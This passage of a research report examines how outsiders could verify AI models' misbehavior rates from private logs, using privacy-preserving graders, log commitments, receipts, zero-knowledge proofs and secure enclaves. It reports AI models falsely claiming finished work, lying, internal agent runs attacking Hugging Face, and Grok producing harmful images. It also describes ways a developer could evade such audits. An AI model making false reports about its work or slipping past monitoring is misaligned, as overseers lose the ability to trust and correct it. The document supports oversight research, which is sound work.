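5. A model checks the summaries and removes those that contain private information.

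Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on almost 20,000 invented conversations in 15 languages. It assigned 94% of them to the correct topic out of 20. On a similar set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy was 84%. Reviewers also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main problem was that summaries of long conversations sometimes left out part of what the user had asked for. A summary could easily leave out a false claim about finished work too, because the claim may take up only one line of a long conversation.

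These tests mostly measured whether Clio recognizes what people talk about. Judging whether Claude lied is harder, so the 94% is weak evidence of how accurately Clio would count lies.

Discarding small groups protects users but can hide rare misbehavior. Suppose 35 of every 100,000 conversations contain a false claim about finished work. A sample of 250,000, about the size of each group's sample in the pilot, would contain about 88 of them. If Clio discarded groups of fewer than 50 conversations, it would keep all 88 if they were in one group, but none if it split them into 44 false claims about files and 44 about emails. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot prove a behavior is absent and is not useful for identifying rare behaviors. Anthropic's safety staff turn off the minimum group sizes when they look for abuse.

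Clio may be more useful for comparing models. Anthropic drew METR's sample of conversations with Claude Code, its coding agent, from a period that included a model release, so that METR could compare use before and after. Researchers could use the same design to test whether a new model misbehaves less. With 125,000 conversations from each model and 35 cases per 100,000 under the old one, they could probably detect a 50% drop in the rate but would usually miss a 25% drop. For the comparison to be fair, the grader would also have to make similar errors on both models.

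In a privacy test on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in Clio's final summaries, but Clio offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed on a local copy of Clio that someone who adds conversations to the data can sometimes make the summaries reveal another person's details. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access, but Annamalai and colleagues doubt that this will be enough. They also argue that the privacy audit of Anthropic's pilot, in which testers failed to identify any users, did not consider this kind of attack.

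Outsiders who rely on Clio have to trust Anthropic to draw a fair sample, run the software as described and release all the groups that pass its privacy checks. They also have to accept a Claude model's judgment of Claude's conduct.

### Sending a program to the data

With remote execution, outsiders can use their own grader. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe software for this from OpenMined, a nonprofit. A check of a misbehavior rate could work as follows:

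1. The developer provides mock data, which are invented records with the same structure as the real logs.
2. The researcher writes a program that includes the grader's instructions and tests it on the mock data.
3. The developer reviews the program, mainly to make sure that it returns counts and not text, and approves or rejects it.
4. The program runs on the real logs.
5. The developer reviews the result for private information and releases it.

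The French video platform Dailymotion tried OpenMined's software in 2023. It loaded a secure server with data on how strongly its algorithm had recommended each video. Outside researchers wanted to know whether the algorithm disproportionately amplified highly suggestive videos. Dailymotion approved their code, and they found that the algorithm did not. Because the researchers never saw the data, the project did not need an extensive legal review.

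LinkedIn made about 70 million rows of data from its recommendation system available in the same way, according to OpenDP, a project that develops privacy software. *OpenMined*, a case study on the UK government's website, reports that four outside researchers sent queries to the two platforms.

These pilots show that companies can answer outsiders' questions without handing over data. But the researchers worked with tables of videos, posts and scores, where a program only has to compare numbers, while measuring misbehavior requires judging free text. Beers and Toner suggest that researchers could use the same setup to study whether a chatbot gives toxic replies, but neither of the pilots they describe in detail did this.

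The other pilot involved an AI developer but did not use its logs. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, and Anthropic tested whether the Institute could evaluate a model with questions that Anthropic could not see. They used a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents are hidden even from the machine's operator. The enclave ran only code that both sides had approved, and it produced certificates to prove this. After setup, the evaluation took less than two hours. But the model was GPT-2, an old public model from OpenAI, and the biology questions were also public, so the trial put no real secrets at risk. Beers and Toner expect that evaluating the largest models this way will require significant engineering.

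Mock data can also give a researcher false confidence. Suppose every failed tool call in the mock logs contains the word "error", but some failed calls in the real logs return an empty result instead. The grader would miss false claims that followed an empty result, and the researcher, who sees only the count, would not know it was too low.

In OpenMined's deployments up to 2025, the data's owner could also reject any question. Beers and Toner argue that companies can no longer cite privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse access, and that legislation should require them to permit important research. Burnat and Davidson similarly call the barriers to platform research institutional rather than technical. Both pairs are probably right about counts from structured data, but neither demonstrates a reliable way to grade private chats remotely. A right of access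 such as Article 40 could stop a developer from rejecting inconvenient questions, but outsiders would still have to trust the developer to run the approved program on genuine and complete logs.

### Adding noise to a count

Correct counts can reveal private information about one person. Suppose a researcher asks how many users received a reply flagged for unsafe help with self-harm, and the answer is 35. The researcher then asks the same question but excludes a small town, and the answer is 34. Anyone who sees both counts and knows that only one person in that town uses the chatbot can tell that this person received such a reply.

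Differential privacy limits what such comparisons can reveal by adding random noise to every result. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. The second number, δ (delta), is a small allowance for exceptions, which is zero in the method below. With ε = 1, adding or removing one record can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. A "record" can be one reply or everything from one user, and the guarantee protects only the unit the developer chooses.

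The Laplace mechanism is a simple way to meet this definition. It adds a random number z drawn from a distribution with the density

f(z) = (ε / 2Δ) · exp(−ε|z| / Δ)

where Δ, the sensitivity, is the most that one record can change the count. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 · Δ/ε, and 95% of the time the noise is no larger than about 3Δ/ε.

Suppose a grader flags 35 of 100,000 replies, one per user. Each user can change the count by at most 1, so with ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, and the published count will usually be between 32 and 38. This barely affects the accuracy of the rate, because random sampling already gives the count a standard deviation of about 5.9, and the noise raises it only to 6.1.

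The published counts are less informative for subgroups. If 2 of the 35 cases involved Portuguese speakers, the published count for them would usually fall between −1 and 5, so readers could not tell whether there were no cases or several.

The noise also increases with the number of replies per user. If the 100,000 replies came from 5,000 users with 20 replies each, one user could account for up to 20 flags, and the noise would have to be large enough to hide all of them:

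| Count to publish | Most replies from one user | Standard deviation of noise | Usual published range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 1 | 1.4 | 32 to 38 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.4 | −1 to 5 |
| 35 | 20 | 28 | −25 to 95 |

A developer could keep only one reply from each of the 5,000 users, but it would then expect to find fewer than two cases. Including more users works better because the noise does not grow with the number of users. With 100,000 users and 20 replies each, the developer would expect about 700 flags, and noise with a standard deviation of 28 would change the rate by only about 1.4 per 100,000 replies.

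Publishing more results also requires more noise in each one, because their ε values add up. If a developer published counts for 20 categories of misbehavior with a total ε of 1, each count would get an ε of 0.05. Even if each user contributed only one reply, the noise in each count would have a standard deviation of 28. More refined methods need less noise than simple addition suggests, but they still can't support an unlimited number of results.

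Differential privacy protects users' privacy from people who see the results, but it does not stop a dishonest developer from reporting false results. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) explicitly assumes that a trusted curator holds the records and releases the protected results. For a misbehavior rate, the curator would normally be the developer. The developer could also blame a small discrepancy on the noise added to protect privacy, so an auditor would need to see the original count.

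### Private summaries of chatbot use

Liu and colleagues, who work at Google, designed Urania to produce summaries like Clio's, but with differential privacy. Urania adds noise when it groups conversations, measures the size of each group and counts its keywords. A model then writes each group's summary from the keywords alone.

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and compared its topics with those from a simplified version of Clio. With no privacy noise, Urania covered 91% of the topics. Coverage fell to 72% at the weakest privacy setting and 8% at the strongest, while the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. They attribute much of the loss to the private grouping method, which placed many group centers far from the actual conversations.

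Even these settings offer fairly weak formal protection. The ε values for all of Urania's steps add up to about 17 at the weakest setting and 5 at the strongest. With ε = 17, a single conversation could in theory make a result 24 million times as likely. But the guarantee describes the worst case. In a simple test with ε = 21, Urania's summaries revealed almost nothing about whether a sensitive conversation was in the data.

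When Liu and colleagues asked a language model to compare the two sets of summaries, it chose Urania's summaries 62% to 70% of the time. Their examples suggest this preference is a poor measure of accuracy. In one, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, and Urania filed the conversation under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

Urania also applies its privacy guarantee to each conversation rather than each user, so someone who chats every day gets weaker protection than the stated ε implies. Liu and colleagues leave user-level protection as an open problem.

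Google has since applied Urania to real conversations in which people asked Nano Banana, its image model, to create or edit pictures (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, 2026). Other researchers are trying to improve on Urania. *CALLIOPE* (2026) presents a method that doesn't use embeddings, and *SHIP* (2026) compares five methods with strict guarantees, including Urania. *SHIP* also points out that earlier work mostly publishes each attribute separately. If misbehavior were reported this way, readers might learn how many conversations contained lies and how many involved coding, but not how many coding conversations contained lies.

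Urania loses accuracy because it has to discover which topics exist, and small topics disappear when it adds noise. A grader that counts one predefined behavior does not need to form groups, so the noise has little effect on the count if the sample includes enough users. Differential privacy is therefore better suited to checking a known misbehavior rate than to discovering a new kind of misbehavior.

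### Testing a grader without reading the logs

All these methods could produce a count of 35 lies per 100,000 replies. An outsider who receives only the count cannot check how many of the 35 flagged replies were really lies, as an auditor who read them could. The count would be the same if the grader had flagged 35 honest replies and missed every lie. At least three techniques can reduce this problem.

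#### Planted test cases

A researcher can estimate a grader's sensitivity by adding known lies to the data and counting how many the grader flags. To get realistic cases, the researcher could use the product from ordinary accounts, give the model tasks it is likely to fail, and keep copies of its replies. The developer should not know which conversations are planted, since it could treat them differently.

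However, it is hard to keep the planted cases secret while protecting privacy. The attack that Annamalai and colleagues demonstrated also works by adding conversations, so a developer might insist on running the planted cases separately, and that would reveal which cases were planted.

Planted cases may differ from real misbehavior, as may the known examples Apollo could use to test OpenAI's monitor. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that Clio scored lower on harmful topics partly because Claude was evasive when it wrote the test conversations, which made them less realistic.

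Measuring the false alarm rate would take far more planted cases. Even if the grader flagged none of 10,000 planted honest replies, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 30 false alarms per 100,000, so false alarms could still account for most of the 35 flags per 100,000.

#### A consented sample

Some users may agree to let researchers read their conversations in full. A random sample of 2,000 replies from such users would contain fewer than one lie on average, so the developer would also need to ask permission from users whose replies the grader had flagged. In a sample of 1 million replies, the grader would flag about 350. If 30% of those users agreed, researchers could read 105 flagged replies. If 80 of these were lies, researchers would estimate that about 76% of the grader's flags are correct, with a 95% interval of roughly 68% to 84%.

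As with donated chat histories, users who agree to let researchers read their conversations may differ from those who refuse, so the grader may be less accurate on the conversations researchers cannot read. The estimate also leaves out any lies the grader missed.

#### Two independent graders

A second grader can reveal errors without anyone reading a conversation. The developer runs both graders on the same replies and releases three counts: the replies that each one flagged and the replies that both flagged. Suppose each grader flags 35 of 100,000 replies and 28 of these are the same. The formula for estimating incidents from two overlapping lists gives 35 × 35 / 28, or about 44 lies. But the same counts could arise in other ways:

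| What the graders did | Actual lies |
|---|---|
| Both caught every lie, and each also flagged 7 honest replies | 28 |
| Each caught 80% of the lies independently, with no false alarms | 44 |
| As in the row above, but both also missed 40 lies of a kind that neither recognizes | 84 |

The last case is a serious possibility because language models often learn from similar data and may share blind spots. To reduce this risk without sending private logs to a competitor, the developer could run another company's openly available model on its own servers.

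Disagreements between graders are useful even when they cannot give a total. Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with harmfulness scores from a Claude model for each group of conversations. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés. A developer could publish a similar comparison for lies to show outsiders which topics its grader handles badly. But the Claude model's scores were not perfect either, and Anthropic supplied both graders.

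Reading a few replies makes these counts much more informative. A vetted researcher or embedded evaluator who read the 14 replies that only one grader flagged could tell which were real lies and which were false alarms. They would still miss the 40 lies that neither grader recognized, and any misbehavior in conversations that the developer left out before running the graders.

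## Proving that a rate was computed from complete logs

A developer can count correctly and still report a false rate if it first removes conversations in which its model misbehaved, and an auditor can easily fail to notice that a few conversations are gone. To rule this out, the developer has to commit to a fixed, complete set of logs before it knows which conversations anyone will check. It can then use cryptography or special hardware to prove that it calculated the rate from those logs.

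### Committing to the logs

A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint of a dataset, published early, that exposes any later change to the data. A hash function produces the fingerprint. It turns text of any length into a short string, typically of 32 bytes, and changing one letter of the text changes the whole string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. A developer could bind itself in five steps:

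1. When the server logs a conversation, it attaches a random number and calculates the fingerprint of both together. The random number stops outsiders from guessing a short message and confirming the guess by its fingerprint.
2. The server sends the user a receipt, a signed promise that this fingerprint will appear in the log.
3. The developer combines the day's fingerprints in a Merkle tree. It hashes them in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one fingerprint, the root, remains.
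4. At a fixed time each day, the developer publishes the root and the number of conversations.
5. An auditor then picks random entries, and the developer has to hand over conversations that match their fingerprints.

If a tree holds four conversations with the fingerprints a, b, c and d, the root is H(H(a, b), H(c, d)), where H is the hash function. To prove that c is in the tree, the developer sends the user only d and H(a, b). The user calculates the root from these and c, then compares it with the published one. Doubling the number of conversations adds one fingerprint to the proof, so the proof for a tree of 100 million conversations needs 27 fingerprints, or less than 1 KB.

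The auditor's checks in step 5 show whether the developer altered a conversation after publishing the root, and they give the auditor a random sample to grade again. They cannot reveal an omitted conversation, because the auditor picks only from entries in the log, so finding omissions requires receipts.

Certificate Transparency already works this way for the certificates that prove a website's identity to a browser. Under the IETF standard *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, anyone who has seen a log's signed timestamp for a certificate can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. Failure to provide that proof is evidence that the log is not operating correctly. The system now protects billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026), which proposes a similar log for the actions of AI agents.

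Certificate logs are public, however, so anyone can copy and search them, while chat logs have to stay private. Users also edit prompts, regenerate replies and delete conversations. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) handles these changes by giving each account its own tree. The user and the server both sign the tree's root, and a deleted conversation leaves a marker. In a Python prototype, the extra data added 0.9% to the size of 21 KB of conversation text. Xing and colleagues want to make chats reliable as legal evidence, not to measure misbehavior, but a developer could combine the account roots in one large tree.

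A dishonest developer could show users the root of a complete tree and give the auditor the root of a trimmed one. In VCT, a user's devices compare their signed roots to detect this. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a proposed design for website certificates, requires signatures from outside parties that verify the log and may also keep a copy. A regulator or university could countersign a developer's daily root in the same way.

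The developer could also lower the rate by adding invented, harmless conversations to the log. Doubling the log this way would halve the rate, and every genuine receipt would still be valid. An auditor could look for invented conversations by contacting the users behind a random sample of entries, although a determined developer could invent users too.

### How many receipts people need to check

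If a developer leaves out a share f of its conversations and people check n random receipts, the chance that at least one check fails is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of conversations are missing at random, 300 checks will expose it with about 95% probability. But random omissions would not improve the reported rate. A developer that wanted a better figure would drop the conversations in which its model misbehaved, and these are much harder to find by chance:

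| What the developer leaves out | Reported rate per 100,000, if the true rate is 35 | Random checks for a 95% chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of conversations, at random | 35 | 300 |
| All misbehavior | 0 | 8,600 |
| Half of all misbehavior | 17.5 | 17,100 |
| A tenth of all misbehavior | 31.5 | 85,600 |

These numbers of checks are large for an auditor but small for the users of a popular chatbot. If a chatbot had 100 million users and one in 1,000 of them checked a single receipt, they would make 100,000 checks, enough to expose even the last case. The checks need to be spread across users in a way the developer cannot predict. Otherwise, it could drop only the conversations of people who never check.

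Checking conversations that are known to contain misbehavior takes far less effort. If the developer dropped half of all such conversations, five checks would have a 97% chance of exposing it. People who catch a model lying and researchers with donated chat histories could therefore check the receipts for those conversations first. The developer might try to keep the cases that users noticed and drop the rest, but before publishing the root it would have to guess which cases those were.

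A failed check proves that the log is incomplete, because a user cannot forge the developer's signature on the receipt. A software fault could also lose a conversation, so a failed check does not prove intent. But if five checks failed and all five conversations contained misbehavior, a random fault would be a very unlikely explanation.

The developer could avoid creating this evidence by withholding the receipt when its grader flags a reply. Users would need software that warns them when a reply arrives without a receipt. Someone other than the developer should write that software, because the developer's app could falsely report that every check had passed.

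### Proving the count with cryptography

After publishing the root, the developer still has to show that it counted correctly. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Here the statement would be that 1 million conversations match the published root and that a particular grader flagged 350 of them. An outsider could check the proof with only the root, the grader's fingerprint and the count.

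To make such a proof, the developer turns the grader's calculation into a huge set of equations and commits to every intermediate value. Random challenges, which the developer cannot predict when it commits, then combine the equations into a few checks. If the developer changes a single step, the checks will almost certainly fail. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts the chance of a false proof passing at about 1 in 10^31, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

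The grader is a language model, so its calculation takes a lot of computing time to prove. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, which needed 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. Two systems published in November 2026, FlashProve and Sable, can handle much larger models. Anthropic built FlashProve with outside collaborators, and Solberg, of the company MoonMath.ai, built Sable. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports FlashProve's performance.

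| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second |
| GPU time compared with running the model normally | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Proof size | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
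| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Keeps the model's weights secret | Yes | No |

The overheads are not directly comparable because the two teams used different hardware and baselines. In August, a startup called Attestable also announced fast proofs for texts of up to 16,000 tokens. However, noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company labels its benchmarks as alpha results, and Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that Attestable has not published its code.

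Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. At that price, proving the labels for 1 million conversations of this length would cost about $64,000 and take 100 GPUs about 11 days. A large developer could afford this for an important rate, but proving labels from a bigger grader or for long agent runs would cost far more.

The developer could save money by committing to all its labels and then proving only a random sample of them. To halve a rate of 35 per 100,000, it would have to falsify 175 of the 1 million labels. Proving about 17,100 randomly chosen labels would have a 95% chance of exposing the falsification and would cost roughly $1,100.

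Neither FlashProve nor Sable can yet prove that a rate was computed from complete logs. Anyone checking a FlashProve proof needs the prompt and the reply, so the method keeps the model private but not the conversation. Sable's proofs reveal some intermediate values, and Solberg recommends them for auditors and for models whose weights are already public. A usable system would have to hide the conversations, link each one to the published root and add up the labels. Nobody appears to have built such a system with a language model as the grader.

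FlashProve and Sable also prove the calculations of an integer version of the model, but companies normally run models with floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers differently. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that in tests of FlashProve, none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer model's top choice at every position.

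This mismatch is a serious problem for proving which model wrote a reply. Song (2026) argues in *FlashProve-Next* that an honest provider sometimes could not produce a proof for a reply it had generated. The mismatch matters less for a grader, because the developer can grade the conversations with the integer version. It would then have to measure the sensitivity and specificity of that version, not the original.

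Song proposes a system that works with ordinary floating-point models and proves only random parts of each calculation. At its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Stricter settings need more samples and more computation. Song has tested the system mainly on small models and has not finished the argument that its fastest version keeps data secret.

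Proofs about individual replies could still help with comparisons between models, where an outsider needs to know which model wrote each reply. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a surprise inspection for this purpose, in which the provider sends a commitment with every reply. The provider cannot save its best model for the auditor, because the auditor poses as an ordinary user and demands the proof only after receiving a reply.

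### Running the grader on trusted hardware

Trusted hardware needs much less computation than a cryptographic proof, but outsiders have to trust the manufacturer. A secure enclave, like the one in the GPT-2 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, would load the conversations, recalculate their root and run the grader. The processor would then issue a hardware attestation, a signed statement that a particular program ran on it unaltered. The attestation would include the root, the grader's fingerprint and the count, so the developer could not attach the result to a different set of logs.

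Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that does something similar with test prompts. They ran three benchmarks, with 500 prompts each, on a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B in an Amazon Nitro enclave. In one benchmark, the model gave toxic replies 2.4% of the time, compared with 2.6% for an uncompressed version on an ordinary GPU. Their design publishes the attested result in a public log and lets users later verify that they are talking to the tested model.

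The prototype produced 1.84 tokens per second, while the GPU produced 202. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on the GPU. Most of the difference was due to the enclave having no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with secure enclaves could reduce the overhead to a factor of about five. Such GPUs exist, but their protection did not extend across several GPUs, which limits the size of the grader.

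The greatest weakness is that the developer, or a cloud company it pays, physically controls the machines. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which summarizes a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, notes that secure enclaves typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. Anyone who extracted the signing key could sign a false count. Schnabl and colleagues cite several other kinds of published attack, including side channels, which reveal secrets through traces such as timing, and memory aliasing, which makes two addresses point to the same memory.

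Running the grader on hardware from several manufacturers would make a false count harder to produce, because an attacker would have to break every system. It would also make the conversations less secure, because breaking any one system could expose them. Song adds that attestation ties a developer to particular chips and does not cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, both of which run AI models.

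### What no proof covers

A root covers only the conversations that the developer logged. Receipts can expose unlogged chats with customers, but internal agents have no outside user to receive one. OpenAI could have left the runs that attacked Hugging Face out of its log, and no customer's receipt would have revealed the omission. Researchers at the AViD workshop discussed sensors that measure how much power AI chips use. These might reveal that a data center had done much more computation than the logged runs would require, but they would not detect a few missing runs.

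*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes a standard log that links each request to its outcome, so that an auditor can spot a request with no recorded outcome. The proposal responded to an incident in January 2026, when Grok generated millions of harmful images while its provider claimed that its moderation was working. Kamimura acknowledges in an earlier version, IETF's *SCITT-Refusal-Events* (2026), that the method cannot detect a system that bypasses the log entirely. The proposal is one person's draft and has not been adopted as a standard.

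Deleted records also make the rate uncertain. Privacy law lets users have their conversations erased, and some business contracts require the developer to delete data quickly. The fingerprints can remain in the tree, but nobody can grade the deleted text. Suppose the developer has deleted 20,000 of 1 million conversations, and its grader flags 350 of the rest. If it cannot prove anything about the deleted ones, the full set could have contained anywhere from 350 to 20,350 flagged conversations, or 35 to 2,035 per 100,000.

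The developer could close most of this gap by grading every conversation before deletion and committing to the label. But a label such as "unsafe help with self-harm" might still count as personal data if the developer could link it to a user. Requiring the user's signature for each deletion would at least stop the developer from passing off its own deletions as the user's.

Cryptography also cannot fix a bad definition or a grader that misses lies. But if the developer made a cryptographic commitment to the grader's instructions before the measurement began, it could not secretly narrow the definition after seeing the first results.

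### Whether developers use these methods

No AI developer appears to have published a commitment to its conversation logs, or a cryptographic or hardware proof, to support a misbehavior rate. Anthropic has come closest with FlashProve, which proves which model produced a reply but not how often a model misbehaves. Anthropic expects FlashProve to help with tools for auditors and regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, citing TechCrunch, reports that neither Anthropic nor any other lab currently plans to deploy it. Anthropic also announced research on trusted hardware in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, but that research aims to protect model weights and user data.

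Developers could adopt commitments and receipts without waiting for proofs that take less computation. An auditor with access to the logs could recalculate the root, run the grader and confirm the count, and users could use their receipts to check for omissions. The daily roots would also protect logs from before the audit, so a developer that hired an auditor in December could not change its logs from March without being detected.
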